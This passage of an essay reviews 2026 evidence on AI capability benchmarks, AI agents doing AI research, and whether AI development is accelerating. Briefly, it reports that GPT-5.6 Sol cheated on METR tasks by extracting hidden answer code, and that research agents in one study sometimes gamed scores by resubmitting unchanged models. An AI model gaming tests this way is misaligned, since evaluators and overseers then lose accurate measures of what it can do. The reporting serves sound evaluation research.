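The first four values come from an update in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The last two values come from METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

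At 80 per cent success, Mythos Preview's horizon is only about 4 hours. If its horizon at 50 per cent is 16 hours, k is about 1, and the formula gives a horizon of 1.8 hours at 90 per cent success and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent. METR hasn't measured those last two horizons, but they illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks if an employer needs more reliable work.

The trend is more trustworthy than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times on those tasks would be too short, and the doubling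 time could also be wrong. This possibility has not been tested.

The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This suggests that models got through the early part of the trend partly because it was easy.

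The method reached its limit in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different values depending on how it treated these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
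- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It had too few long tasks to tell whether progress has stopped or sped up.

In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment and ten colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models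 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Tests drawn from paid work

Other tests use tasks that people do for a living. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A model receives a request, often with reference files, and returns a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts from the same occupation then compare it with a human professional's version, without knowing which is which.

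In the first results, from September 2025, the experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 the following March. It gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2. On that test GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so the figure is of little use to them.

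*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different impression. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. That result dates from October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

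GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in about 39 per cent of GDPval comparisons, but completed under 2 per cent of the freelance projects. The gap arises partly because the freelance projects are longer, and many require video, audio or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. Each GDPval task also comes with most of the information the model needs and requires only one product. A freelance project may require several files that must be consistent with one another, and a client will refuse the whole delivery if one of them won't open.

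How testers count partly finished work also matters, because a system can do most of the work in almost every project and finish hardly any of them. Suppose a project has ten requirements, and a system meets each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit it scores 90 per cent, but it completes the whole project only 35 per cent of the time. If it meets each requirement 65 per cent of the time, it completes about 1 per cent of projects. Real failures cluster in the harder projects, so the actual gap between partial credit and completion would be smaller.

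The same question arises for OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer with mouse and keyboard. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks in the original 2024 version, and the best model at the time completed 12 per cent. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are different, so the similarity to the old human score is a coincidence. The 72.6 per cent could mean that the model finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks, which would be good enough for many office jobs, or that it got about three-quarters of the way through each one, which would leave somebody to finish them all.

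Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, but this is one of the few tests of this year's models graded by people who need the work done.

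Another recent test, AutomationBench, covers business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 53.9 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent, though it had nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4.

### A score for breadth

Each of these tests covers one kind of work, whereas human-level AI has to do every kind. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to measure breadth directly. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their measure comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. It has ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

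| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are more useful than the total. GPT-5 gained 10 points or fewer on every ability, and most of its improvement came from five of them. It gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. These scores are more than a year old, and later models may have a different profile.

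Adding up the points hides weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. If you multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root (the geometric mean), GPT-5 would get zero, because it scores zero on storing long-term memories. That is too low, since GPT-5 plainly has some general ability, but the total of 57 overstates how well it could do a job that depends on long-term memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to giving every ability the same weight.

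A score of 57 per cent also doesn't mean that AI is 57 per cent of the way to AGI. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units like a thermometer's, so nobody can say whether the last 43 points are harder than the first 57. Even an AI that scored 100 might not notice what needs doing, as an adult with a job has to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

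### Objections to the scores

The most common objection is that the tasks are too well specified. A test needs answers that somebody can grade, so its designers leave out work in which the goal is unclear or success takes months to judge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses the objection, since the player has to discover the goal. But each game has a goal that software can check, whereas a manager who asks for "something we can show the board" may not know what she wants until she sees a draft.

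Ramez Naam, a technology writer, tries to measure how much this matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty requests and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, and an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times longer than those Naam found.

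Naam's choice of 80 per cent also makes the gap look especially large. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So these agents can often do tasks much longer than 16 minutes, but not dependably. Naam is right that METR's numbers don't apply directly to office work. His comparison is better evidence about how reliable AI is than about which tasks AI can't do.

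A common objection to METR's headline figure is that a model at its 50% horizon fails half the time. One success on a hard task is enough to show that a machine can do it, provided that it wasn't luck. But a company that wants to replace an engineer needs to know how often the work will be wrong and how much it will cost to check. Checking costs less for a program that either runs or doesn't than for a legal memo whose errors may come to light a year later. People fail too, but METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

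Some newer tests measure consistency. On AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This is a stricter standard than the usual average score, and closer to what an employer needs.

Test questions and answers may also leak into training, because models learn from huge amounts of internet text. ARC Prize guards against this by reporting the best scores only on tasks that it doesn't publish. It's harder to guard against a developer who trains a model on thousands of similar tasks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT. The model does learn to do those tasks, but its score exaggerates what else it can do.

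Systems that did well on ARC-AGI-1 scored almost nothing on the newer ARC-AGI-3 at first, so much of their skill had not carried over. But AI took only six months to pass 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about five years to pass 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Developers may be getting better at training for each new test, or the models may be getting better at learning, and the scores don't show which. Benchmarks can also be unreliable. Of the eight that Epoch reviewed in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

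Sceptics also say that AI models don't learn on the job. A new employee gets better over months as she learns who knows what and which mistakes to avoid. Most AI models start each conversation with the same underlying network, which is why GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories. Developers compensate by giving models notes, searchable files and room for very long conversations. Reynolds regards these as ways to fake a lasting memory, but how well they work matters more, since a person who relies on a good notebook also gets the work done.

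ARC-AGI-3 shows that relying on notes can work well over a short period. Astra learned each game as it played, wrote down the rules in a compact shorthand it invented, and needed fewer actions than most people. The big difference between the two harnesses also shows how much the model's performance depends on what it can remember. But each game is short, and what the model learns in one is of little use in the next. None of these tests has a model do the same job for six months, so they don't show whether notes are enough for work that long.

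The last objection is that AI's skills are uneven. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to serve the finished models. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on jobs from hacking a keyboard to starting a business. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), he calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His standard for AGI also covers only intellectual work at a computer.

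AI's uneven performance is a good reason to deny that human-level AI exists, since human-level AI must be able to do *every* cognitive task. It is weaker evidence against the possibility claim, because the weak spots have moved as models improved, and nobody has found one that is sure to remain. It is even weaker evidence against the successor claim, which requires only skill at AI research.

### Claims of incapacity that AI has overtaken

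The clearest case is abstract reasoning about new problems. For years critics could cite ARC-AGI-1 as evidence that AI systems only recombined what they had seen. When ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, it expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. Astra's results contradict that expectation. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that trained systems will fail in situations unlike their training examples, at least where the rules stay fixed. The games don't test their prediction about conversation and social life, which is harder to test.

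AI has also solved research-level mathematics problems that some thought were beyond it, at least where the answer can be checked. It is getting better at long strategy games too. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

A more modest claim has held up surprisingly well. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Models have improved greatly since then, and many could now do a good part of an assistant's work. But the best model still scores only a little over half on AutomationBench's business workflows, which would be too low for a human assistant to keep the job.

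## Experiments on AI doing AI research

An AI system that can't replace an executive assistant might still be able to design a better AI system. That work has several parts. To test whether removing repetitive web pages from a model's training data would improve the model, for example, a researcher has to choose that question over others, design a fair comparison, write and run the code, fix whatever crashes, and judge whether the result is real and worth building on. AI could be excellent at some of these parts and poor at others, and the part it does worst limits how much it can do alone.

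Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research in much the same way. They point out that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and seldom test how well AI generates or ranks ideas. But they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

### Writing and speeding up code

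The largest gains are in making code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

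The comparison between the models is fair, since they all start from the same code. Comparing them with people is less exact, because a person reaches the 4-times speedup in at most a day's work, and a team with a month might get much further. The speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, as Anthropic acknowledges. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code behind the largest models, so Claude is unlikely to make those models train 52 times faster.

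An earlier case shows how small the effect on real training can be. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to a program. Software scores each new version, and the best versions go back to Gemini for more changes. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the piece took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. Gemini had helped to improve its own training, but people chose what to optimise and wrote the program that scored each version.

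Later systems go a little further. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a collection of coding agents that modify their own code and are kept if they do best on two coding benchmarks. This resembles Bostrom's seed AI, except that parts of the search process stay fixed and the agents rewrite the software around the language model, not the model itself.

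An AI system that does well on a fixed test doesn't necessarily make programmers faster. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

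METR began a follow-up later that year and reported on it in 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error included zero. The tools had improved, but the experiment had also become harder to run. Many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

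The slowdown is in the past, but people still overestimate their own speed. Anthropic cites METR's research on such overestimates as one reason to think that its own staff's reports of higher productivity are somewhat exaggerated. Automatic tests can also mislead. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code by recent agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

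### Designing experiments towards a fixed goal

Designing an experiment is harder than speeding up a given program, because the agent has to come up with an approach. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached roughly 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

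In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then had about half an hour on one chip to train a small model. A separate program scored that model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent started again.

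The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so training for a single benchmark did not raise their score. The rules also excluded methods that copied answers from a stronger model or clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

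The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours but didn't eliminate them. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap in the runs that compared it with simpler versions.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy scores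 also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. There is stronger support for the conclusion that agents can try far more ideas for the same money, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to start. But they still depended on human ideas, since every agent could read the published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique, which comes from an earlier paper.

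A smaller trial comes closest to the successor claim. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received only part of its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had done much of one stage in building a stronger model, but this stage improved the model's behaviour rather than its capability, and people had built the model that Sonnet 5 started from.

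### Choosing what to do next

When experiments are easy to run, deciding which ones to run becomes a larger part of the job. Anthropic tested this skill on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave Claude the session up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

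Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher did badly in them. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If those rates hold for Mythos Preview in general, about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be wrong turns for it to match them overall. The improvement between models gives some support to the successor claim, but the researchers were probably still better at choosing the next step.

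Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent's judgement over a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

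The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This surprised nine of the project's eleven collaborators, who had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches. The problems began when those ideas failed. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the other project, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents could request AI reviews of their drafts, which found many of the faults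 that human reviewers later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. They couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company limits what the model can do in advanced AI research.

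Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. I don't think these problems explain scores as low as 1 and 2, particularly since the AI reviews contained the same criticisms. A more important limitation is that no human researcher tried to answer either question in six days, whereas the original authors had spent months. We therefore know that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a person given the same deadline.

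Poor judgement does more harm when nobody can easily check the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Dishonesty is only part of this problem. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents reported negative results openly but concluded too much from weak experiments.

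### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier determines whether each task succeeded, and the company groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty from January to July 2026. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

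Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, so their success rate overstates how often they can complete such tasks alone. Researchers seldom used agents for high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

Naam is more pessimistic about these results in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He reads them as showing that the length of task agents complete without help 80 per cent of the time stayed near 15 minutes. This reading and OpenAI's report of rising success rates can both be true if most of the improvement came on longer tasks.

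Suppose agents' success rate falls with task length along the S-shaped curve that METR uses. At first, agents complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Later, they complete half of two-hour tasks. If the curve has also become flatter (its steepness k has dropped from 1 to 2/3), they still complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, but they complete 39 per cent of four-hour tasks, up from 20 per cent. The later curve gives a success rate of about 44 per cent for tasks of just under three hours, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours.

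Naam's reading is therefore consistent with OpenAI's results, but it describes the part of the curve that may have changed least. OpenAI also finds that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level work, so a 15-minute task in July may have been harder than one in January. In his later post, which uses data up to October, Naam finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The slow growth matters most for the successor claim if agents have to work unsupervised, because small failures accumulate over a long project. It matters less if a researcher can correct those failures easily.

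### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to research problems in about three years. In both fields, progress often comes from trying huge numbers of ideas and combining results from neighbouring areas. Both also offer ways to check automatically whether an idea worked, so developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice.

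The experiments partly support him, as the agents did best when a computer could score their work:

| Experiment | Parts of research tested | What scored the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task | Writing and running code | Running time and correctness checks |
| Anthropic's supervision project | Designing and running experiments, writing code | A measure that people had fixed in advance |
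| Chen and colleagues | Designing and running experiments, writing code | Safety benchmarks |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Choosing what to do next | A copy of Claude that knew how the session ended |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Everything except choosing the main question | Authors of the original papers |

Patel (2026) answers several critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One is a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that AI only needs to become good at AI research, which would then improve its other abilities. Once that happens, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

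This reply assumes that improvements found through narrow research carry over to other kinds of work. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that both proved useful almost everywhere. These are good examples, but they are two of the field's biggest successes. A typical change that raises a benchmark score may help much less with other work.

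Cindy Wu, another critic, objects that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that AI research already has such measures. The main one is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which developers can calculate exactly. He also suggests testing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

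Prediction of unseen text is the best of these measures, since improving it has driven much of the progress in language models. But some ideas show their benefit only in large, expensive training runs. The video game test costs less, but rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 hasn't made AI reliable at office work. Passing the relativity test would be extraordinary evidence, but the test would be a poor way to train a model, because nearly every attempt would fail and developers would learn little from the failures.

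Patel also worked with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, to compare public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved methods of filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in any other subject. This answers part of Wu's objection, but the comparison leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers build practice tasks and have to decide what counts as doing them well.

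The hardest skill to score is what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It may take months to find out whether such a choice was right, so a model can't practise making them thousands of times as it can practise proofs. Anthropic agrees that people still have better taste than AI, but argues that AI could greatly speed up progress without it. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it.

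If Anthropic is right, agents can already do much of the work that the successor claim requires, and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found would slow AI development only a little. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. They also suggest that AI might acquire taste if an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use its verdicts as the automatic score that is now missing. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft of either paper, both of which were bad. That result is promising, but it doesn't show that the reviewer can tell good research from bad, since one that rejected everything would have done just as well.

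## Records from inside AI companies

If AI agents already do much of the routine work in AI research, the companies that use them most should be making faster progress. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies keep their newest models and most of their research data private. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures about their own research, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks.

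### How much of the work AI does

The simplest of these figures is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic says that before February 2025 Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code accepted into the company's shared code base. The share was over 80 per cent in May 2026. By September it had passed 90 per cent, according to an amended share-offering document described in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, says AI writes 50 per cent of new code at Google.

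The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how fast research is going. If AI writes the code while engineers decide what to build at the old pace, the share can reach 90 per cent and little else changes. The volume of code is slightly more informative. In the three months to 30 September, Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But for the second quarter of 2026, the company had reported only eight times as much as in 2021 to 2024. Unless output rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, the two figures probably measure different things.

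Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from the eightfold rise how much more research each person gets done. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and in all of the several standard economic models he applies, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and says that some colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code that passed automatic tests.

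Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrate the work of other models. Even accurate ratings would not measure how important the work was. Claude could lead a quarter of the research by running routine experiments while people made every major decision.

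OpenAI's figures include the success rates of its agents on research tasks and the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that runs its coding models. But a company can use far more AI without getting results much sooner. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target rather than a measured result.

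### How a capability index works

To find out whether AI speeds up research, METR measured the results with a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. A single benchmark can't show further progress once models get almost everything right.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that is comparable with the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

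P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty gets the question right 73 per cent of the time, and a model one unit below gets it right 27 per cent of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Two models can then get comparable scores without taking the same tests, as long as other models link those tests.

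Epoch sets the units of its mathematics scale by convention, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with other measures of AI ability, a one-point gain need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on this scale.

Anthropic has its own version of the public index, the AECI. It includes scores for models the company hasn't released, which makes it more useful than the public one for tracking how quickly Anthropic's research is moving.

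### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

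Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some internal disagreements about the evidence.

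The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks that a benchmark can score, which are also the tasks companies can most easily train their models on. If judgement and other hard-to-score skills improved more slowly, the index would overstate overall progress. METR also considered whether growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference between that result and the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its figure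 could be the better measure of real progress.

A single jump can also look like a lasting increase in speed. Suppose an index normally gains 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 9. The index gains 1.9 times the usual amount that year, then returns to gaining 10 a year. Claude Mythos Preview looked like such a jump, since Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was on the pre-Mythos trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this explanation is defensible if one looks only at public models, but argues that it fails once the newer internal models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, and several models above the old trend are harder to dismiss than one.

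| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

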